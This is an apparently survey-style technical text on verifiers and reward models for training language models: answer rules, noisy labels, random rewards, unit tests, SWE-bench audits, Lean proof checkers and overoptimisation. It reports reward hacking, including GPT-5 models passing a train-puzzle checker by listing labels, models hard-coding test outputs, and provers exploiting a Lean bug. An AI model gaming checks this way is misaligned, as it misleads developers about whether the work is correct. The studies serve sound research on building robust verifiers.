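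Developers often combine such rules with an answer check and give partial credit. When Zhu and Kang trained models to write database queries, a query that returned the right data scored 1, a wrong one scored 0, and an output without the required tags scored −1. The table lists only "Binary/Text" as the output of rule-based checks. One could defend that entry by treating this example as two yes-or-no rules whose results the developer then turns into a number.

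This defence does not work for rules that calculate a degree. A penalty for every word over a limit is one example. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, describe another, from an earlier method called RLCR. The policy states its confidence $s$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and the reward is

$$R = c - (s - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.2 loses only 0.04.

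Luo and colleagues' own method goes further by making the reward depend on the other outputs. In a batch of four, the weights from the least to the most confident answer are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. The reward is the weight if the answer is right and minus the weight if it is wrong. A fixed formula computes these rewards from a gold answer and a stated confidence, so "Score" belongs in the table's entries for both types. If all the answers to a question are wrong, a binary reward gives the model nothing to learn from, but a graded one can still favour the least confident answer.

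### When the annotation is wrong

Even a perfect rule will mark answers incorrectly if the answer key is wrong. Earlier work had suggested that this does very little damage. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba, on labels that were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of that of a model trained on correct labels. Zhu and Kang therefore set out to measure the damage.

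Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those wrong labels by hand and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases an answer checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form, an error described in the previous section. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem, compared the labels with the lists, and removed 16.4% of the data. This left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

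A model trained on this cleaned set of wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 8 to 10 points lower on other competition problems. It did about as well as a model rewarded for any boxed answer, whatever the box contained. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. When half the labels were wrong, none of five modified training algorithms eliminated the drop, including one designed to correct for faulty rewards.

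These wrong labels were the model's own earlier mistakes, so the policy could easily reproduce them. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. A developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

Errors by human annotators do similar harm. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with reference queries, and found errors in 372 of them. They trained five models on both the original examples and a corrected version. Training on the originals gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower.

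### When the rule tests the wrong thing

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff et al.) describes a checker that accepts worthless outputs even though its annotations are right and its comparison is exact. Each task describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Many differently worded rules can be correct, so the checker applies the model's rule to the trains and tests whether it gives the right labels, rather than comparing it with a reference rule.

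A model can satisfy this checker by listing the answer for each train, such as "train 0 is eastbound". To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and run the same output again. A list then fails because it uses the old names, but a rule about red cars still works.

Helff and colleagues gave a range of models 1,000 tasks each. GPT-5 Nano used the shortcut on 368 of them, including 184 of the 250 hardest. GPT-5 Mini used it 83 times at its highest reasoning setting and never at its lowest, and the full GPT-5 used it 4 times. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR, never used it. This classification is a presumption for the OpenAI models. Two open models that did have RLVR, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, also never used the shortcut. OLMo 3.1, a successor with longer RLVR training, used it 13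 times.

Helff and colleagues got better evidence about the cause by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in the checker. In the copy trained with the original checker, the rewards from that checker and from the renaming test rose together until about step 250. After that, the original checker's reward kept rising while the renaming test's levelled off, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the copy trained with the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covered only one small model and one kind of puzzle.

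The repair is also a rule and needs no new annotations, but someone has to notice what the old rule left out. Checking only for the right labels seems sufficient until a model passes the check by listing trains.

### Why random rewards sometimes work

Random rewards can improve a model's accuracy even though they carry no information about which answers are correct. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with such rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the Qwen model. There are several explanations for these results.

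Clipping limits how much the training algorithm can change a token's probability in one update, as a proportion of the old probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while a token at 5% can rise only to 6%. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to help it with maths.

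Qwen may have seen MATH-500 during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the model from reasoning towards recalling memorised answers.

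Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to details of the algorithms and evaluations. In their experiments, random rewards did not reliably improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the effect of clipping is too small to act as a useful signal. They find that clipping makes the outputs less varied, which does not by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains in Llama and in QwQ, another Qwen model, and conclude that memorisation cannot fully explain the gains. They argue that the result depends on how capable the model was before the random training began.

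*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens and assigned rewards at random. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, an OLMo 2 checkpoint's score on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens without the instruction gave a very different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

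The random-token experiment is the most informative of these, because a model cannot recall memorised solutions when there are no problems in front of it. It suggests that much of the gain comes from drawing out abilities and formatting habits the model already had. Memorisation may still inflate the scores that started the dispute, and the studies use different prompts, models and settings, so no single explanation is established.

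When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as the reference answers, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. Such random labels reward the policy only when its answer matches a wrong number, whereas rewards assigned by coin toss treat right and wrong answers alike.

A higher benchmark score after training does not show that the verifier supplied useful information. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing the score with results from training on random and format-only rewards, and testing on questions newer than the model.

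### Keeping the rule or keeping the answer

The annotation and the rule are separate, so a developer can replace either one. Zelikman and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a majority vote among a model's own answers could replace the answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and the usual rule rewards the answers that match it.

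Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of training only 37% of these labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. If 2 of 16 answers are "150", 1 is the correct "145", and the other 13 are all different and wrong, the label is "150". The rewards for those 13 answers are still right, because each wrong answer gets a 0. The high figure is less reassuring than it looks, since both of the answers that earned a reward are wrong.

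TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, though the model may have memorised this benchmark. TTRL works best on small sets of questions. In a longer majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. The reward rose because the policy's answers agreed with each other more often, and the rule rewarded agreement whether or not the answers were correct.

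VeriFree and RLPR use the reference answer without a rule. After the policy has written its reasoning, they compute the probability that it would write the reference answer next, and use that probability as the reward. Suppose the reference is "1/2", and the policy would now write "1/2" with a probability of 60% and "0.5" with 30%. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.6. An exact-match rule would give 1 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest, which has the same average. VeriFree thus avoids the randomness of sampling an answer but has the same false negatives as exact matching, because the 30% for "0.5" adds nothing to the reward.

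RLPR computes the reward by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.08 and the average is 0.63, so one unlikely token lowers the reward much less. On general questions, responses that human labels marked correct got a higher reward than wrong ones about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule and 69% for a model trained or prompted to verify. Correct paraphrases still get too low a reward.

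Like the other untrained model-based verifiers, these methods have no row in the table. The policy itself gives the score.

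## Code interpreters and proof checkers

A verifier for code runs the program and compares its behaviour with what the task requires. Matching the code with a stored answer does not work, because two correct programs may not have a single line in common. Guan and colleagues call this type of verifier a code interpreter, after the software that executes the program. The interpreter alone cannot determine whether a result is right, so somebody must also write tests with the expected results, which are a kind of golden annotation.

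### Running a program against tests

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the number of minutes from one clock time to another, less than 24 hours later. A model writes this:

```python
def minutes_between(start, end):
    h1, m1 = start.split(":")
    h2, m2 = end.split(":")
    return (int(h2) - int(h1)) * 60 + int(m2) - int(m1)
```

A unit test calls the function with chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. The three tests here check that 14:40 to 17:05 gives 145, 09:00 to 09:30 gives 30, and 08:15 to 08:15 gives 0.

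In a typical set-up, described in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), the verifier extracts the Python code from the model's response and runs it with the tests in a separate process, limited to 10 seconds and 2 GB of memory in case the code contains an infinite loop. The reward is the share of tests that pass, minus a penalty if the code has a syntax error, crashes or times out. A shorter program in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns 1 if all tests pass within three seconds and 0 otherwise. The textbook warns that a real system also needs a hardened sandbox (an environment that the code cannot escape from) and no network access, because the verifier runs code that nobody has read.

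The separate process also protects the training run. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), an early method for training on test results, gives every test run its own process. Before this fix, some generated programs crashed so badly that Python's usual error handling could not catch the crash, and the main program got stuck.

One run can return a verdict, a number or a message. The next table gives all three for different versions of the function's last line.

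| Last line | Binary | Score | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return (h2 - h1) * 60 + m2 - m1` | Fail | 0 | "Line 4: TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for -: 'str' and 'str'" |
| `return int(m2) - int(m1)` | Fail | 0.67 | "Expected 145, got -35" |
| `return (int(h2) - int(h1)) * 60 + int(m2) - int(m1)` | Pass | 1 | "3 passed" |

The score depends on the choice of tests as well as on the program. The version that scores 0.67 ignores the hours, and it passes two of the three tests only because they start and end within the same hour. With more tests like 14:40 to 17:05, its score would approach zero.

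### Penalising a single line

Before RLTF, methods for training on unit tests gave every token in a program the same reward. Liu and colleagues kept such a reward, with 1.0 for a program that passes all the tests, −0.3 for one that runs but fails a test, and −0.6 for one that crashes. They then added two more. One depends on the share of tests passed:

$$R = -0.3 + 1.3 \times \frac{N_{\text{pass}}}{N_{\text{pass}} + N_{\text{fail}}}$$

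A program that passes two of three tests gets a reward of 0.57. Training compares each program's reward with that of the best program the model has written so far for the same problem, so it still discourages a program that scores 0.57 if an earlier one passed every test.

The other addition uses the line number in Python's error message. For most kinds of crash, Liu and colleagues apply a penalty of −0.3 only to the tokens of the faulty line. They scale the penalty so that a short line has as much weight as a whole program. If the program has 60 tokens and the line has 15, each token in the line gets four times the penalty. They penalize the whole program for timeouts and endless recursion, because no single line caused them. They apply no penalty for indentation errors and unclosed quotation marks, because these have many possible causes.

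This is why the classification lists granularities finer than the full trajectory for code interpreters. The reported location is only approximate. The `TypeError` above occurs on line 4, but converting the text to numbers on lines 2 and 3 would fix it equally well. When a program runs and returns −35, the interpreter reports no faulty line.

Liu and colleagues trained CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems.

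| Training | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of correct programs only | 1.30% | 17.80% |
| Plus one reward for the whole program | 1.37% | 18.31% |
| Plus the line penalty | 1.41% | 19.32% |
| Plus the reward for the share of tests passed | 1.45% | 19.92% |

The gains are small, but they rank in the same order at every number of attempts Liu and colleagues tried. In a similar experiment with a larger model, the method was better at removing crashes than at correcting a program's logic. Fewer programs crashed after training. Some of the repaired programs passed, but others ran and gave wrong results, so the share of programs that failed a test rose.

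### What the tests leave out

The version of `minutes_between` that passes all three tests is wrong for intervals that cross midnight, which none of the tests cover. From 23:50 to 00:10, it returns −1,420 instead of 20. Passing a set of tests establishes that a program gives the right results on those inputs, but whether it does so on other inputs is a guess. That guess is less reliable if the policy can see the tests. Prompts for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, usually include the three tests for each task, and Liu and colleagues note that this sometimes encourages models to write the expected outputs directly into the code.

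Liu, Xia and colleagues measured how much missing test cases matter in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). HumanEval, then one of the most widely used benchmarks for code, had 164 tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. Their tool, EvalPlus, raised the average to 764.1. For each task, ChatGPT read a reference solution and suggested about 30 difficult inputs. A program then made many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The expected results came from running the reference solution on each input.

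Almost all of the 26 models scored lower with the extra tests. GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. ChatGPT scored higher than the open model Phind-CodeLlama on the original tests (73.2% to 71.3%) but lower with the extra tests (63.4% to 67.1%). One of ChatGPT's wrong programs was supposed to return a sorted list of the items that two lists share. It passed all the original tests even though it converted the sorted items to a set, which does not keep their order.

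Most of the new tests were redundant. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a selection of about 16 tests per task, nearly as low as on the full collection. Keeping the tests that other models' wrong programs had failed was the most effective selection method.

Liu, Xia and colleagues also found 18 defects in the reference solutions, affecting 11% of the tasks. One solution was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. The original tests did not reveal this error.

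### Training on leaky tests

Weak tests inflate models' benchmark scores, but whether training on them makes a model worse is a separate question. A wrong program that passes the tests is rewarded every time the policy writes it, so the error doesn't average out as random noise would. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. One copy got its rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from the roughly 105 tests per task that EvalPlus had generated for MBPP. Zhang then compared the copies on 292 other tasks, using EvalPlus tests for both.

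The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but was 0.20 points behind on the other tasks. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a gap of less than 1.5 points, and the upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75 points.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and found leaks in 77 tasks, where at least one program passed the original tests but failed the new ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on these tasks failed the new tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the new tests and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Many of the others failed because the new tests were faulty, used inputs that the task excluded, or required a convention that the task did not mention, so enlarging a test suite also introduces errors.

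Zhang argues that the effect was small because training mostly preserved mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones. The untrained model produced the same kinds of wrong output, and these made up about 15% of the rewarded programs throughout training. If a group of samples contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, the two get the same reward, so training does not favor the wrong one. The danger is greatest when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass.

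Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, showed similar leaks. The confirmed share of wrong programs was 45.37% for DeepSeek's model and 62.78% for Meta's. Continuing to 800 steps did not increase the leaks, although the experiment with Meta's model was too small to rule out a moderate rise. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer tasks.

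*Arctic-SWE* (2026) did find a clear benefit from better tests. It trained agents on 4,889 long software tasks, with either the original tests or strengthened ones. The agents trained with strengthened tests scored higher at every step compared. They scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the others never scored above 55.5 in 350 steps. The original tests were known to be too loose on all of these tasks, whereas Zhang found leaks in fewer than a third of the MBPP tasks. Longer tasks also leave more room for a program to be wrong in ways that a few tests miss. Either difference could explain why the results disagree.

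Attempts to strengthen tests can introduce faulty ones. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, but 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

### The standing of SWE-bench Verified

Audits have also found that wrong patches can pass the tests in repository-level benchmarks, where a model has to edit a whole software project. The best known of these benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. The model sees the issue and the code but not the tests. Its patch must pass both the tests that failed on the old code and the tests that check that nothing else has broken.

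In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious flaws, most of which caused the tests to reject correct work. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch with a different function name fails. Another task describes only one of three issues that the original developers fixed together, but its tests cover all three.

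The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorised the name from a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. A high score may therefore reflect what a model has memorised about the tests' hidden requirements.

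OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem human reviewers chose most often was that the tests were too weak, so incomplete fixes could pass. Other tasks had tests that were too strict and could reject correct fixes.

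Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that laboratories still report scores on SWE-bench Verified, and that Anthropic says in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that some problems may have been memorised. *Arctic-SWE* still used the benchmark in October 2026. Using it to compare two versions of one model is more defensible than using it to compare the best models of different companies, since both versions were probably pretrained on the same data. Ganhotra proposes that every published score should come with an account of how people checked the tests, what unstated requirements the tests enforce, and how the score changes on a cleaner subset.

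### Proof checkers

A proof can cover every possible input, which a finite set of tests generally cannot. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepts only those in which every step follows from the rules of logic. Guan and colleagues mention Lean as a program-based verifier that can check individual steps, but their table has no row for proof checkers. Lean fits best in the code interpreter row, because it accepts or rejects a proof and returns an error message if a step fails.

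For `minutes_between`, a formal statement could require that, for any two clock times, the result lies between 0 and 1,439 and, added to the start time, gives the end time on a 24-hour clock. The version above has no valid proof, because the statement is false for 23:50 and 00:10. If the statement mistakenly covered only times on the same day, the same faulty function would have a valid proof, and the kernel would correctly accept it. The statement would then omit the midnight case, as the tests did earlier.

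The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for mismatches between the two in five widely used sets of Lean problems. They ran automatic checks on 13 published versions, with about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. Of these, 398 came with a machine-checked certificate of a defect, such as a counterexample. The counts are not error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and a warning may be a false alarm.

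Some defects come from Lean's arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without causing an error. Other defects come from translating the problem into Lean. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the equality cases. In a problem about repeating patterns, the formal statement assumed that no shorter period existed but did not exclude a period of zero. Zero always counts as a period in Lean, so the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

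The software around the kernel can also fail. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let the `apply?` command report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem in the usual way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. If the problem file includes a needed statement as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, a prover can also cite it instead of proving it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend listing the axioms behind each proof and using a stricter checker called comparator, which allows only a small set of axioms.

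These defects can push scores up or down. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers that had solved none of the originals then solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions, respectively. Repairing statements in the ProofNet benchmark that were easier than intended lowered the provers' scores. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible total score does not show that the statements are sound.

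The translation matters even more when a verifier checks answers written in ordinary language. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that turns each answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct. Simple answer checkers reach higher precision in mathematics, although on different data.

Language models can help find bad translations, but not reliably. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 92 problems and asked it to check each one for six kinds of error. It found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person who knows both Lean and the mathematics still has to check its warnings.

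## Outcome reward models

Developers can train an outcome reward model (ORM) to rate qualities that unit tests and proof checkers cannot measure, such as whether a summary is useful or a letter of apology has the right tone. They train it on either solutions labelled correct or incorrect, or pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other.

### Training on correct and incorrect solutions

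Even in mathematics, an answer key covers only problems that someone has already solved. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to check answers to new problems. They used GPT-3 models and GSM8K, a dataset they had built.

1. They fine-tuned one model, the generator, on the 7,500 training problems. They stopped after two passes, because further training made its solutions less varied.
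2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A solution got the label 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, whatever the reasoning looked like.
3. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels.

For a new problem, the system uses best-of-N selection on 100 solutions. With $v$ for the verifier's prediction and $c$ for the label, the loss that training reduces is the squared error:

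$$L = (v - c)^2$$

A prediction of $v = 0.8$ has a squared error of 0.04 if the solution is correct ($c = 1$) and 0.64 if it is wrong ($c = 0$). Classifiers more often use the cross-entropy, $-c\ln v - (1-c)\ln(1-v)$, which gives 0.22 and 1.61 in the same two cases. Cobbe and colleagues tried both losses and found a negligible difference.

On the full dataset, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size solved slightly more problems than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. This comparison somewhat favors the verifier, since generating 100 solutions with the small model takes about three times as much computation as generating one with the large model. With little training data, the verifier did not help. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that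 their verifiers often relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

### Training on preferences

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, but people can still choose between two answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used such choices to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with the layer that produces token probabilities replaced by one that outputs a single number.

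The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the labeller's actual choice, averaged over all the pairs from a prompt with $K$ answers:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r_\theta$ the reward model's score. Suppose the model scores two answers at 2.0 and 0.5. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first answer is then $\sigma(2.0 - 0.5) = \sigma(1.5)$, or 82%. The pair adds 0.20 to the loss if the labeller prefers the first answer and 1.70 if they prefer the second. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the gradient on the scores is about four and a half times as large if the labeller prefers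 the second answer.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Bradley–Terry formula follows from a simple model of human choice. A person perceives the value of each answer with a random error and picks the answer that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly.

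The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the example just as well, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores until answers written by their labellers averaged zero. Scores for different prompts are still not comparable, because the labellers never compared answers to different prompts. Adding 3 to every score for only one prompt would leave the loss unchanged.

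Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns only the preferences of the people who labelled its data. They divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

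### The ORM row in the table

Guan and colleagues' *Search, Verify and Feedback* lists the granularity of ORMs as "Full trajectory" in its table and cites Cobbe and colleagues as an example. However, Cobbe and colleagues' verifier makes a prediction after every token by default. *Trust but Verify!*, a survey of verifiers by V, Rathee and Anand (2025), also classes it as an outcome verifier but notes that it has solution-level and token-level versions.

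An outcome reward model is trained with one label for the full trajectory. Every token in a solution has that same label, which depends only on the final answer. If 40% of the solutions that begin with a certain sentence end correctly, the prediction with the smallest squared error after that sentence is 0.4. The verifier therefore learns to estimate, at each point, the chance that the solution will end correctly. In one published example, its score is high at first and drops after the solution gives a total of $64 instead of $88. The training labels for a process reward model usually apply to individual steps instead.

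The token-level verifier improved more slowly at first but ended up more accurate than a verifier that made one prediction at the end of the solution. The single-prediction verifier soon began to overfit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, closed most of the gap in accuracy.

The table also lists all four verification forms for ORMs. An ORM outputs a score. Sorting scores gives a ranking, and applying a threshold gives a yes-or-no result. For a verifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions, 0.5 is a natural threshold because a score above 0.5 means the solution is more likely right than wrong. A Bradley–Terry model has no natural threshold because its zero is arbitrary, but a developer can check whether an answer scores higher than a reference answer to the same prompt.

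A reward model can write a critique only if it is generative, meaning that it writes out a judgement as a language-model judge does instead of giving a single number. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier could still produce text, because they trained it on language modelling at the same time, but it learned to write solutions to maths problems, not critiques.

### Too much optimisation

Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. They suggest that a larger search is more likely to find a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the answers of several top-scoring solutions worked better than using only the highest-scoring one.

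Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in detail. This would have required a vast number of human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

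They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. For best-of-N selection it depends only on the number of samples:

$$K_N = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 3.6 for 100 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed one curve for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning:

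$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 samples. The policy would lose all its gains at $d = 5$, but best-of-N would need about 200 billion samples to reach that point. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

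They link the two coefficients to two kinds of error. Some of a proxy's errors are random, and choosing the highest score favours outputs whose scores are too high by luck, so the true gain is smaller than the proxy score suggests. Under fairly mild assumptions, it is still positive. The decline, which $\beta$ represents, comes mainly from outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when the policy's answers have become far too long.

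Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a divergence penalty from the reward to limit overoptimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this kind of penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

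The decline also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Gao and colleagues' curves don't account for errors in human labels, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. A human labeller may choose an answer that only looks right.

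Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, a share $p$ of these answers is relevant to any given prompt, and the developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a divergence of $K$. The gain in true reward is then at most about

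$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so optimising beyond $K = \ln(pM)$ risks overoptimisation without raising the limit. The limit grows very slowly with data. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, the predicted form $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. But $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. They have not yet tested the rule with human labels or by training a policy.

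### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers usually test a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers before using it to train a policy, because training is expensive. *RewardBench* (2024) gives the model a prompt with one better and one worse answer, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, and for most prompts the model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on *RewardBench*.

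Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest score in their results, at 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more general model, scored 79.5% as a judge but did better than the Skywork model on maths (89.8% to 77.6%). Researchers still train policies with the Skywork model, as in *PoEM* (2026).

Reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 predict their accuracy in best-of-N selection well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, and the accuracy of their choices had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. This is perhaps unsurprising, because picking one answer out of 16 is nearly the same task as picking one out of four, as RewardBench 2 requires.

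In reinforcement learning, a higher-scoring reward model does not always produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 different reward models. Very weak reward models produced poor policies, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the top-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These had been trained from a different base model than the policy, or on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own base model using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model.

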